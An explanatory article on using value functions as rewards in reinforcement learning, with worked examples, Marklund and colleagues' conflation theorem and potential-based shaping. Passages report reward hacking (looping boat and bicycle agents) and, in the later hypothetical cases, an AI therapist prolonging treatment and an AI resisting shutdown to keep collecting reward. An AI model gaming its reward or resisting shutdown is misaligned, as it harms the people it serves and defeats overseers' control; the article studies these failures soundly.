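# Using Value Functions as Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning

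## Reward, value and four ways to use one as the other

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Engineers have used it to play board games, control robots and, more recently, improve the answers of large language models. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to make the total reward as large as possible. The reward function, which produces these numbers, is a rule that somebody has to write down or fit to data, and the trained agent's behaviour depends heavily on it.

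Reinforcement learning also uses a value function. The reward function gives the reward for the current step, while the value function gives the total reward that the agent can still expect from a given point. Both assign a number to a situation, and a higher number is better in both, so it is easy to use one as the other. People do this deliberately to speed up learning, and also without noticing. Some ways of doing it are harmless, but others ruin the agent's behaviour even when the value function is exactly right.

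### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s,a,s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Some processes run forever, while others have an end state, after which the episode stops and the agent receives no more reward.

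A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. That sum is the return, and most work discounts it, so that later rewards count for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9, each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10%, so a reward ten steps after the next one has a weight of about 0.35. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. With γ = 0.9, an agent that receives 1 at every step forever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

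A small example shows what can go wrong. Two squares, A and B, lie in a row and lead to an end state G. In each square, the agent can stay or move forward, from A to B and from B to G. Entering G gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. This reward function is the true reward, meaning that it expresses what the designer wants. The agent should reach G and, because of the discount, do so without delay.

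### Value and the Bellman equation

Good decisions often have poor immediate rewards. The lecture notes *Value Functions* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrate this with a queue. A customer arrives with probability 0.5 at each step. Slow service costs nothing and finishes serving a customer with probability 0.4 per step; fast service costs 30 per step and raises that probability to 0.7. Each waiting customer costs 1 per step. The queue holds 20 customers, and a customer who arrives when it is full leaves, at a cost of 500. Until the queue is full, slow service always has the better immediate reward. Yet the optimal policy, at a discount factor of 0.99, switches to fast service once more than 12 customers are waiting. This threshold follows from the value function, which accounts for the losses that a long queue makes likely, and appears nowhere in the reward function.

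Two value functions matter here. The optimal state value, V*(s), is the expected return from state s if the agent acts optimally from then on. The optimal action value, Q*(s,a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, wise or not, and acts optimally afterwards. In the notation of *Value of an Optimal Policy*, a page of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, Q* depends on V* as follows, with the sum running over every possible next state s′:

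Q*(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) × [R(s,a,s′) + γV*(s′)]

V*(s) is then the largest Q*(s,a) among the actions available in s, and an optimal policy picks an action that attains it. The optimal values therefore satisfy the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who developed this approach in the 1950s. In this equation, the value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, for the best available action. By a theorem in Van Roy's notes, exactly one function V* satisfies the equation in every state when the discount factor is below 1, so the equation defines V* even though value appears on both sides.

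We can solve the equation for the two squares by working backwards. V*(G) is 0 because the episode is over. In B, moving forward is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Staying earns nothing now and keeps the agent in B for another step, so it is worth at most 0.9 × V*(B). Hence V*(B) = 1 and Q* for staying is 0.9. In A, moving forward is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while staying is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| Square | Action | True reward | Q* | V* of the square | Advantage |
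|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| A | forward | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | stay | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| B | forward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column holds the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). In *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026) explain it as the benefit of deviating from the current policy by choosing a different action. No deviation can improve on an optimal policy, so under that policy the best action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative advantage.

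G is the one place the designer wants the agent to reach, but it has the lowest V* of the three because value includes only future reward, and there is none after G.

### How value gets into the reward

One reason to use values as rewards is to speed up learning. If the only reward is at the far end of a long corridor, an untrained agent may wander for a very long time before receiving it, so designers add rewards for getting closer. A value estimate is an obvious source of these rewards and is usually already available, since almost all reinforcement learning algorithms estimate value functions, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

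Reward functions learned from human choices have a less visible problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If Alice enjoys vegetables, eating them is a terminal goal, something she wants for itself. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, eating them is an instrumental goal, something she wants only because of what it leads to. An assistant that can't distinguish these cases may keep cooking vegetables for Alice when she would much rather have a healthier ice cream. In reinforcement learning terms, when Alice chooses vegetables for her health, her choice reflects value, but the assistant has recorded it as reward.

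The result in either case is a proxy reward, a reward function that the agent trains on and that may differ from the true one. Marklund and colleagues reject the hypothesis that this difference does little damage because an agent rewarded for being in situations a person considers promising learns to do the task as a person would. An example with two squares shows why the hypothesis is doubtful but not always wrong.

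### Four uses, run on the two squares

There are at least four things one can do with a correct value function:

1. Pay the agent, at every step, V* of the square it is in.
2. Pay it Q* of the action it takes.
3. Keep the true reward and add the discounted change in V*, which is γV*(s′) − V*(s).
4. Leave the reward alone and have the agent make the greedy choice by Q*, that is, pick the action with the highest score now without adding up later scores.

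Suppose an agent in B receives V* of its current square as its reward. If it moves forward, it collects 1 for its step in B and the episode ends. If it stays forever, it collects 1 at every step, for a return of 10. So it stays and never receives the true reward. Waiting ten steps before entering G also gives a higher proxy return than entering at once, about 6.9 instead of 1, but reduces the true return from 1 to 0.35.

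Using V* as the reward counts the same future reward more than once. This world contains a single unit of reward, and V*(B) = 1 is a forecast of that unit, but an agent rewarded with V* receives it again on every step it spends in B. The agent therefore gains by delaying. Even if it walks straight from A to G, which has a true return of 0.9, the proxy gives it 0.9 in A plus 0.9 × 1 in B, or 1.8, twice the true return. With three squares on the way to G, the proxy would give three times the true return, because each square adds the same future reward once more. A designer could try to offset the gain from waiting with a bonus for entering G, but the bonus would have to exceed 9, or 99 at a discount factor of 0.99.

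Using Q* as the reward can keep the agent from finishing, even though Q* ranks the actions correctly. In B, moving forward gives a reward of 1 and staying gives 0.9. But the agent maximises its return, and by staying it gives up only 0.1 now and can collect another reward on the next step. Staying once and then moving forward returns 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, compared with 1 for moving forward at once. Staying forever returns 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the rewards are fixed at 0.9 and 1 and only the discount factor that the agent applies to them varies, staying is better whenever that factor exceeds 0.1, so only an agent that almost ignores the future behaves well under this reward.

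Adding the discounted change in V* to the true reward reverses this result. Moving from A to B now gives a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and moving from B to G gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Staying in B gives 0 + 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and staying in A gives −0.09. Correct moves therefore get zero reward, while every delay is penalized. An agent that waits in B for ever loses a discounted total of 1, which equals the true reward it gives up. This is potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding such differences preserves the optimal policy whatever function of the state is used as the potential.

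The resulting rewards are the numbers in the advantage column of the table. Shaping lowers every Q* by the potential of the state, as derived in the solutions to a problem session in a Stanford course on reinforcement learning. When the potential is V*, subtracting it leaves the advantage. An action's immediate reward now equals its long-run value, and an agent with any discount factor, even 0, finishes. Baroncini and colleagues study algorithms designed to bring this about. Their policy always takes the action with the highest current reward, and the algorithms adjust the reward until that policy is optimal, whereas ordinary methods hold the reward fixed and improve the policy.

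Choosing actions greedily by Q* produces the same behaviour without changing the reward. The agent moves forward in both A and B, since 0.9 exceeds 0.81 in A and 1 exceeds 0.9 in B. As Van Roy puts it, access to Q* turns a multi-step decision problem into a single-step one. The same scores made the agent wait when they were used as rewards, because it then added them up over time. One could equally describe greedy choice as training with Q* as the reward and a discount factor of 0.

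V* alone does not allow the same shortcut. An agent in B that moves only to neighbouring squares with a higher V* stays put, because V* is 1 at B and 0 at G. To choose well from V*, it has to add the true reward for each move, such as 1 for entering G, so it still needs the reward function and must know where each action leads.

### What belongs in the reward

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, give designers a rule that fits these results. The reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. In their example, a chess program should receive reward for winning, not for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because it might otherwise find a way to capture pieces and still lose the game. Captured pieces have value because they tend to lead to wins, and a program that collects reward for them has the same incentive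 as the agent waiting in B.

The rule still lets a designer use what he or she knows about chess. Sutton and Barto recommend putting such knowledge into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates, where experience can correct it. Doing this is close to adding changes in value to the reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that uses the potential as its initial Q-values makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives the shaping rewards. The third use is therefore consistent with the aim of the advice, although it formally changes the reward.

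All of this assumes exact values, which designers don't have outside toy worlds. An agent that started with a correct Q* would need no training. Designers have only a learned or guessed estimate, and greedy choice can be sensitive to its errors. In B, the values of the two actions differ by only 0.1. If an estimate puts staying at 1.05 instead of 0.9, the greedy agent stays forever, because each time it is back in the same square with the same scores, and its true return is zero. A higher discount factor leaves less room for error. At 0.99, the difference would be only 0.01.

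A poor estimate can still be useful if something checks it against the true reward. Van Roy describes a computer player for a version of solitaire in which every card is visible from the start. It uses the points that Microsoft's Klondike program awards for individual moves as rough action values. Its first policy picks the move with the most points. The player then improves on this policy by simulation. It tries each possible move, plays the game out under the first policy, and prefers moves that led to a win. Several rounds of this, each building on the policy from the round before, bring the win rate to about 70%, compared with 36.6% for a prominent mathematician who had studied the game for years. The points guide the choice of moves, but the player's goal is to win the game rather than to collect points.

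Real systems rarely separate reward from value. The number the agent receives may come from a person judging how well things are going, or from a model trained on such judgements, and it may mix reward and value in unknown proportions. Which of the four uses still produce the behaviour the designer wants under those conditions, and how badly do the others fail when the value is only an estimate?

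## A three-state world where a little value in the reward gives the worst result

The example with squares A and B showed what goes wrong when V* replaces the reward altogether. A more likely mistake is a reward function that is mostly right but gives a little credit to states on the way to something good. Marklund and colleagues constructed a three-state world in which even this small error leads to the worst possible behaviour.

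### The three states

At each step the agent can move or stay, and its reward depends only on the state it is in.

- In the common state, the reward is 0. Moving succeeds with a small probability ε, and otherwise the agent remains where it is.
- At the instrumental goal, the reward is −1. Moving always leads to the terminal goal, and staying keeps the agent in place.
- At the terminal goal, the reward is M, a large number. Whatever the agent does, it is back in the common state one step later.

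The paper's main diagram uses M = 20 and ε = 1/15. With these values, an agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, then one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step, which is the highest average any policy can achieve. An agent that never leaves the common state earns 0. The worst policy leaves the common state and then stays at the instrumental goal, earning −1 at every step there. Marklund and colleagues call a policy severely misaligned if it averages −1, because that is the lowest possible average.

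### Average reward and relative value

This process never ends and the paper does not discount later rewards, so the return of a good policy would be infinite. The paper instead ranks policies by their average reward per step:

r_π = limit, as T grows, of E[r(S₀) + r(S₁) + … + r(S_{T−1})] / T

Here π is the policy, S₀, S₁, … are the states the agent visits, and E is the expected value. The highest average any policy can reach is r*, which is 19/17 in the example.

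Value needs a similar adjustment. The paper subtracts r* from each reward before adding the rewards up, so that only the surplus or shortfall against the optimal average counts. The relative value of a state s is then

V*(s) = limit, as γ approaches 1, of E[(r(S₀) − r*) + γ(r(S₁) − r*) + γ²(r(S₂) − r*) + …]

for an agent that starts in s and acts optimally.

Only differences between states matter, so we can set the value of the common state to 0. An agent that starts at the instrumental goal instead skips 15 unrewarded steps on average. Each step is worth 19/17 to an optimal agent, so this head start is worth 15 × 19/17, or about 16.8. An agent that starts at the terminal goal collects 20 and is in the common state one step later, which makes its head start worth 20 − 19/17, or about 18.9. (The end state G had the lowest value in the earlier example. Here a state's value includes the reward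 for being in it, so the terminal goal has the highest.)

The instrumental goal therefore has the lowest reward of the three states but almost the highest value. Any value that leaks into the reward function will raise the instrumental goal's reward a lot.

### How much value is too much

Marklund and colleagues define conflation as a weighted mixture. A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value with degree β if there are a positive number c and a number k such that, in every state,

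c·r̂(s) + k = (1 − β)·r(s) + β·V*(s)

The degree β is greater than 0 and at most 1. At β = 1 the proxy is V* itself, and at β = 0.01 it is 99% true reward. The definition allows for c and k because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change which policy has the highest average. It also assumes that V* is not a rescaled copy of r, since mixing the two would make no difference.

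The paper's formulas imply a numerical threshold for its example, though the paper doesn't calculate it. With c = 1 and the common state at 0, the proxy reward is 17.76β − 1 at the instrumental goal and 20 − 1.12β at the terminal goal. The table shows the consequences for several values of β.

| β | Proxy reward, instrumental goal | Proxy reward, terminal goal | Average proxy reward if the agent always moves | True average of the policy with the highest proxy reward |
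|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.05 | −0.11 | 19.94 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| 0.13 | 1.31 | 19.85 | 1.24 | −1 |
| 0.20 | 2.55 | 19.78 | 1.31 | −1 |

An agent that stays at the instrumental goal receives the number in the second column at every step. At β = 0.13 that number overtakes the average from always moving, and the best policy under the proxy becomes the worst under the true reward. Up to that threshold the conflation doesn't reduce the agent's true reward, but beyond it the agent gets none of the reward it could have earned and loses 1 per step.

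Lemma 4 in the paper's appendix gives the exact condition. Staying at the instrumental goal has the highest average proxy reward if its proxy reward exceeds that of the common state and also satisfies

r̂(instrumental) > [r̂(common) + ε·r̂(terminal)] / (1 + ε)

With ε = 1/15 and the common state at 0, the right-hand side is one sixteenth of the terminal goal's proxy reward. Substituting the two formulas gives 17.76β − 1 > (20 − 1.12β)/16, which holds when β is above 68/539, or about 0.126.

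The threshold depends heavily on the world. Marklund and colleagues draw diagrams for the first four combinations below. The thresholds again come from Lemma 4, not the paper.

| ε | M | Best true average | β above which the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 1/15 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 1/5 | 20 | 2.71 | 0.29 |
| 1/15 | 20 | 1.12 | 0.13 |
| 1/1000 | 1000 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

When ε is small and M is large, the threshold is roughly ε + 1/M. The 1/M term cancels the penalty of −1, and the ε term matches the average from always moving.

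In the last row, a proxy that is 99.8% true reward is about at the limit. The error is tiny relative to the reward of 1,000 at the terminal goal, but at the instrumental goal it changes the reward from −1 to about +1. The value there is nearly 1,000, so even 0.2% of it outweighs the true reward. Whether an error counts as slight therefore depends on where one measures it, and β makes it look small.

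A bonus written by hand can have the same effect. Suppose a designer sets the proxy to M/20 at the instrumental goal and leaves it equal to the true reward everywhere else. With ε = 1/15, this bonus is slightly too small to trap the agent, because it would have to exceed M/16. With ε = 1/1000, any bonus above M/1001 traps the agent.

### The theorem and the picture behind it

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this pattern within the three-state world. Suppose the proxy always conflates reward and value to at least some degree β*, however small. Then, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1.

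The proof computes the differences in value between the states as above, but for general M and ε. It then substitutes them into the definition of conflation and checks the conditions of Lemma 4, showing that ε < β*/3 and M > 9/β*² are sufficient. These bounds are stricter than necessary. For β* = 0.13, they require M to be above about 530, but the agent already fails at M = 20.

However small β is, some three-state worlds make it disastrous, so no single amount of conflation is safe in all of them. In any given world, though, a small enough β is harmless, and a designer who knew M and ε could work out how much was safe.

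The paper also explains the result geometrically. In the long run, a policy spends some fraction of its time in each state. The three fractions add up to 1, so they correspond to a point in a triangle whose corners each represent always being in one state. With ε = 1/15, no policy can spend more than 1/17 of its time at the terminal goal, so the points the agent can reach form a smaller, very flat triangle along the bottom edge. Two of its corners represent staying permanently in the common state and staying permanently at the instrumental goal. The third, slightly above the edge, represents the policy that always moves, with fractions of 15/17, 1/17 and 1/17.

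The average reward is a weighted sum of these fractions, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the picture. As Marklund and colleagues note, a corner that lies furthest in this direction is always an optimal policy. The true reward points almost straight up, towards the terminal goal, so the top of the flat triangle is optimal. But the top is barely higher than the corner at the instrumental goal, and tilting the direction slightly towards that corner makes it optimal instead. Mixing in V* tilts the direction this way. A smaller ε makes the triangle flatter, so even less tilt is needed.

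### Better optimisation, worse results

An agent that picks its actions uniformly at random does fairly well in this world. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, it spends on average 30 of every 33 steps in the common state, two at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It therefore earns 18 every 33 steps, or about 0.55 per step, while a perfect optimiser of the proxy at β = 0.13 earns −1 per step. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) similarly prove that, under certain conditions, random behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence. Their theorem is much broader, and is about misspecified objectives in general and not about conflation.

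Discounting also raises the threshold, from 0.13 to about 0.25 if the agent discounts later rewards by γ = 0.9 and the proxy mixes in the correspondingly discounted values. This is because the reward of nearly 20 is only one step away from the instrumental goal, while the long wait that follows it counts for less. The paper uses an undiscounted average, which gives the wait its full weight and makes the agent easier to trap.

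An average of −1 is the worst possible in this world, but the worst possible result can still be mild. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes comparing an agent's performance with what the designer would get by deploying no agent. If the three-state world stays in the common state without an agent, that baseline is 0, so the agent at the instrumental goal does harm. By the paper's reasoning, harm alone is not catastrophe, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline. The example shows that the agent can do as badly as its world allows, but the size of the loss depends on the world.

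### Which other worlds are like this

Warnings against rewarding subgoals are much older than this paper. What Marklund and colleagues add is an account of when even a slight mixture is enough. They point to two properties of the environment:

1. Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
2. Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

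The two squares nearly have both properties. The agent can enter G only once, and it can stay in B indefinitely without earning anything.

Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and the paper leaves a general theorem about environments with the two properties to future work. According to the paper, its definition of conflation is also probably too strict for real settings, since a learned reward function will rarely be an exact weighted average of r and V*, even when expectations about the future have clearly influenced it. The paper does prove that one common way of learning rewards from human choices can yield V* itself, but that result assumes an idealised chooser.

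The first of the paper's two hypothetical cases is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a patient faces a thought that triggers a compulsion, such as washing hands, and refrains from acting on it, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. Suppose developers learn a reward function from professionals' choices between therapy transcripts, and the function gives some reward for short periods of restraint. The rewards stop when a cured patient leaves, so the AI could collect more by prompting short periods of restraint indefinitely and never building up to a cure.

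Both properties are plausible here, because each patient can be cured only once while the early exercises are easy to repeat. A provider would probably notice patients who never improve, and Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-intentioned company would fix the problem. They worry that the repaired reward function might favour some other intermediate step and need another repair.

In the second case, a person wants an AI system to shut down. The usual argument for expecting resistance is that a system needs to keep running to achieve almost any other goal. Marklund and colleagues give a different reason. Steps towards shutdown are valuable to the person, so a conflated reward function rewards them, and the system can keep collecting this reward only while it remains on. This requires a preparatory step that the system can repeat or prolong. If it can save its files and close its connections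 only once, waiting brings no further reward, unless the proxy also rewards the state of being nearly shut down. The paper includes no experiment for either case.

### Does rewarding the means merely speed up learning?

The three-state world also lets us test more closely the hypothesis that rewarding intermediate steps helps and does no harm. Van Roy (2025) rejects this hypothesis based on this example in his lecture notes, *Reward Learning*.

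With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the proxy reward is higher at the instrumental goal than at the common state when β exceeds about 0.056. For β between that threshold and 0.126, the agent has an immediate incentive to leave the common state, and the optimal policy is still to continue to the terminal goal. In this range, the proxy reward gives the learner useful guidance and does no harm, as the hypothesis predicts.

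Staying within the range is difficult. At M = 1000 and ε = 1/1000, it runs only from about 0.001 to 0.002, so a designer would have to know the world very well to aim for it. Above the range, the proxy still speeds up learning, but the agent quickly learns to stop at the instrumental goal. More training does not help, because stopping there is already optimal under the proxy. Rewarding changes in value avoids this problem, as it did in the two squares.

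### Do trained agents maximise reward at all?

Theorem 1 is about policies that maximise the proxy reward, but training may not produce such policies. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that we should think of reward as something that shapes an agent, not as the agent's goal. In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to put the trash there. The robot may well become inclined to put trash away and have no interest in the button.

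Turner also doubts that mathematical guarantees of optimality apply to realistic agents. These guarantees assume thorough exploration, but an AI that tried every action at least once in the real world would soon destroy itself. His essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without building a model of the world. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) point out that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal.

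Experimental evidence supports the idea that agents can learn something other than what earned the reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

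Turner's point about goals, however, has little effect on the three-state result. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 whether it wants reward, likes being there or has just acquired a habit. Turner makes a related distinction in a later post, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, where he explains that his original claim was not about specification gaming, in which a system meets its objective as written but not as intended.

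His point about exploration matters more. It has little effect in the three-state world, because there are only two actions and every route to the terminal goal passes through the instrumental one. A learner that tries staying there even occasionally will discover that staying earns more reward. Larger worlds are partly similar, since high-value states tend to lie on the way to the goal and an agent that makes progress will reach them first. But the agent also has to try staying in them. A system that begins by imitating people who always move on might never do so, and then training could not reinforce staying.

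Some agents fall into the trap in practice, including one in an Atari game that stopped at the top of a ladder. What to expect of today's most capable models is less clear. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats it as a serious possibility that training produces models that pursue reward, or something close to it. Results about optimal policies would describe such models better than they describe the agents Turner has in mind. Marklund and colleagues concede part of Turner's case, noting that developers often stop reinforcement learning early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters, which does not explicitly optimise any objective while in use. They leave open when such a system will still behave as though it did.

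## The bicycle that rode in circles, and paying for changes in value

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, had a problem much like the one in the three-state world. They wanted an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. Randløv describes the balancing task in *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent chooses one of nine combinations of handlebar twist and weight shift. It receives −1 if the bicycle falls and 0 otherwise, and it has to stay up for 1,000 seconds, in which it rides 2.8 km. Because this reward does not depend on direction, an agent that had learned only to balance would rarely reach the goal, 1,000 metres away, by chance.

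Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal. In their first experiments they did not punish it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Suppose the reward is proportional to the distance gained. A lap of radius r takes the bicycle 2r metres closer to the goal and then 2r metres further away. The agent is rewarded only for the approach, so it earns reward for 2r of every 2πr metres it rides, a little under a third, whatever the radius. The direct route earns reward on every metre but ends after 1,000 metres. Without discounting, and leaving aside any reward for arriving, circling earns the same total after about 3.1 km, or 19 minutes at the speed of the balancing task, and the total then keeps growing without limit. The calculation shows that the agent lost no reward by riding away from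 the goal, but it doesn't explain why the agent settled on circles of that size, because discounting favours the direct ride.

Toryn Klassen's lecture slides on *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* illustrate the fault with four squares in a row and a goal beyond the last. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move to the right along the row makes that move worth +2, while a move back to the left is still worth −1. Going right and then left is a loop, a sequence of steps that returns to its starting state. Each loop earns +1, so repeating it often enough earns more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

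OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the same fault in a boat-racing video game, CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for finishing the race. The trained agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared, and scored 20% more on average than human players.

Current training methods are vulnerable to the same problem. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) used PPO, a common algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely, to train agents to cross a 9-by-9 grid through a single gap in either a wall or a line of lava that ends the episode. In one condition, the agent received a bonus whenever its straight-line distance to the goal fell and no penalty when it rose. The agent did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs. Stepping back and forth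 between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and can earn a discounted total of about 2.0, which is comparable with the return from reaching the goal.

### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

The remedy is to charge as much for moving away as one pays for moving closer. Potential-based shaping does this by adding to the true reward R the discounted change in some potential Φ:

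F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that R + F and R have the same optimal policies, however badly Φ is chosen. If γ is 1, the theorem also requires that every policy is certain to reach an end state eventually, and that Φ is 0 there.

The proof works by cancellation. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The discounted sum of the added terms is

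[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the next one subtracts it. The same happens to the potential of every later state except the last, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the process runs forever with γ below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches 0 as T grows. If the episode stops at an end state with a potential of 0, the term is 0. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's actions can't affect it because s₀ comes before any of them. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. This is also true when outcomes are random, because the terms cancel on every path and so also on average. The gaps between policies stay the same too, so a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return before shaping still falls 0.1 short afterwards.

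Ng, Harada and Russell's own proof uses the Bellman equation. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q*, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped process, with Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) in place of Q*(s,a).

In Klassen's row of squares, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 give the same bonus of 3 for a move to the right but also subtract 3 for a move to the left. The loop that earned +1 now earns −2, as it did with no bonus.

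### What "necessary" means

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that the potential-based form is necessary if the designer assumes nothing more about the environment. For every bonus F that is not the discounted change in some potential, there is at least one combination of transition probabilities and true rewards in which adding F makes a wrong policy optimal. The paper sets aside the case of multiplying all rewards by a positive number, which is harmless.

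The result matters to a designer who has to choose a bonus without knowing the environment. A bonus that is not potential-based can still preserve the optimal policy in a particular task. In the three-state world, a proxy with 10% value in it is not potential-based, since it changes what the agent earns by staying put, but its optimal policy is still correct. A designer who knows the task therefore has more bonuses to choose from. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising the full set of reward transformations that preserve a task's optimal policies.

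*medR* (2026), on learning treatment policies from clinical data, points out that the invariance guarantee is useful only if the base reward already defines ideal behaviour. Its base reward is mortality. Strictly invariant shaping cannot correct for what mortality leaves out, so the paper keeps potentials as indicators of a patient's changing health but gives up the guarantee. That is a reasonable choice if the base reward is poor, but the theorem then no longer protects against loops or other side effects.

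### The best potential, and a bad one

Since any potential is safe, the designer can choose one for speed. The ideal choice is V* itself. The expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s is then

E[R + γV*(s′) − V*(s)] = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = A(s,a)

This is the advantage, so the best action also has the highest immediate reward on average, as it did in the two squares. The optimal value of every state in the shaped process is 0, so there are no delayed consequences to learn. When outcomes are random, though, a single reward can be misleading about which action is best.

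Ng, Harada and Russell's grid-world experiments illustrate both points. The agent starts in one corner of a square grid and has to reach the opposite corner. Each step costs 1, there is no discounting, and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Because a move towards the goal gains about 0.8 squares on average, they estimated the value of a state as

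Φ₀(s) = −(number of squares to the goal, counted along rows and columns) / 0.8

On a grid ten squares wide, for example, the start is 18 moves from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. The paper compares agents trained with Φ₀, with half of Φ₀ and with no shaping, and reports that potentials of this kind can substantially reduce learning time.

A single step from a square away from the walls shows why. Two of the four directions lead closer to the goal, and we assume that a slip is equally likely to go in any of the four.

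| Potential | Average reward for trying to move closer | Average reward for trying to move away |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| ½Φ₀ | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Φ₀ | 0 | −2 |

Without shaping, the agent can't tell the two moves apart until it has reached the goal and worked backwards. With Φ₀, the difference shows up immediately but not reliably. An attempt at the correct move earns 0.25 nine times in ten but −2.25 when a slip takes the agent the wrong way, so the agent still has to average over several tries.

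A second experiment added numbered flags that the agent had to collect in order before reaching the goal. When the agent had completed n of the five subgoals, the potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t was an estimate of the total number of steps, so each flag raised the potential by t/5. This increase rewards an intermediate step, as the disastrous reward at the instrumental goal did. But the agent receives it only when the potential changes, so it earns nothing more by standing at a flag it has already collected.

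Suppose a designer overestimates the value of square B and sets its potential to 3 instead of 1, with 0.9 for A, 0 for the end state G, and γ = 0.9 as before. Entering G from B now gives a reward of 1 + 0 − 3 = −2, while staying in B gives 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3. An agent that maximizes only the next reward will stay, and a learner may also tend to stay early in training. But staying forever gives −0.3 at every step, for a discounted return of −3, while entering G at once returns −2. The difference of 1 is exactly the true reward for entering G. Waiting one step before entering returns −2.1, which is 0.1 less than entering at once, and the delay reduces the true return by the same amount.

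So an error in Φ can delay learning, perhaps for a very long time, but it cannot change which policy is best. An error in an estimate of V* can change the best policy when that estimate is the whole reward, because the reward has no other term to correct it.

### Leaving out the true reward

The protection depends on the agent still receiving the true reward. Suppose instead that the designer rewards only the changes, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The intermediate terms cancel as before, and the agent's whole return is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Without discounting, this is the estimate at the final state minus the estimate at the start.

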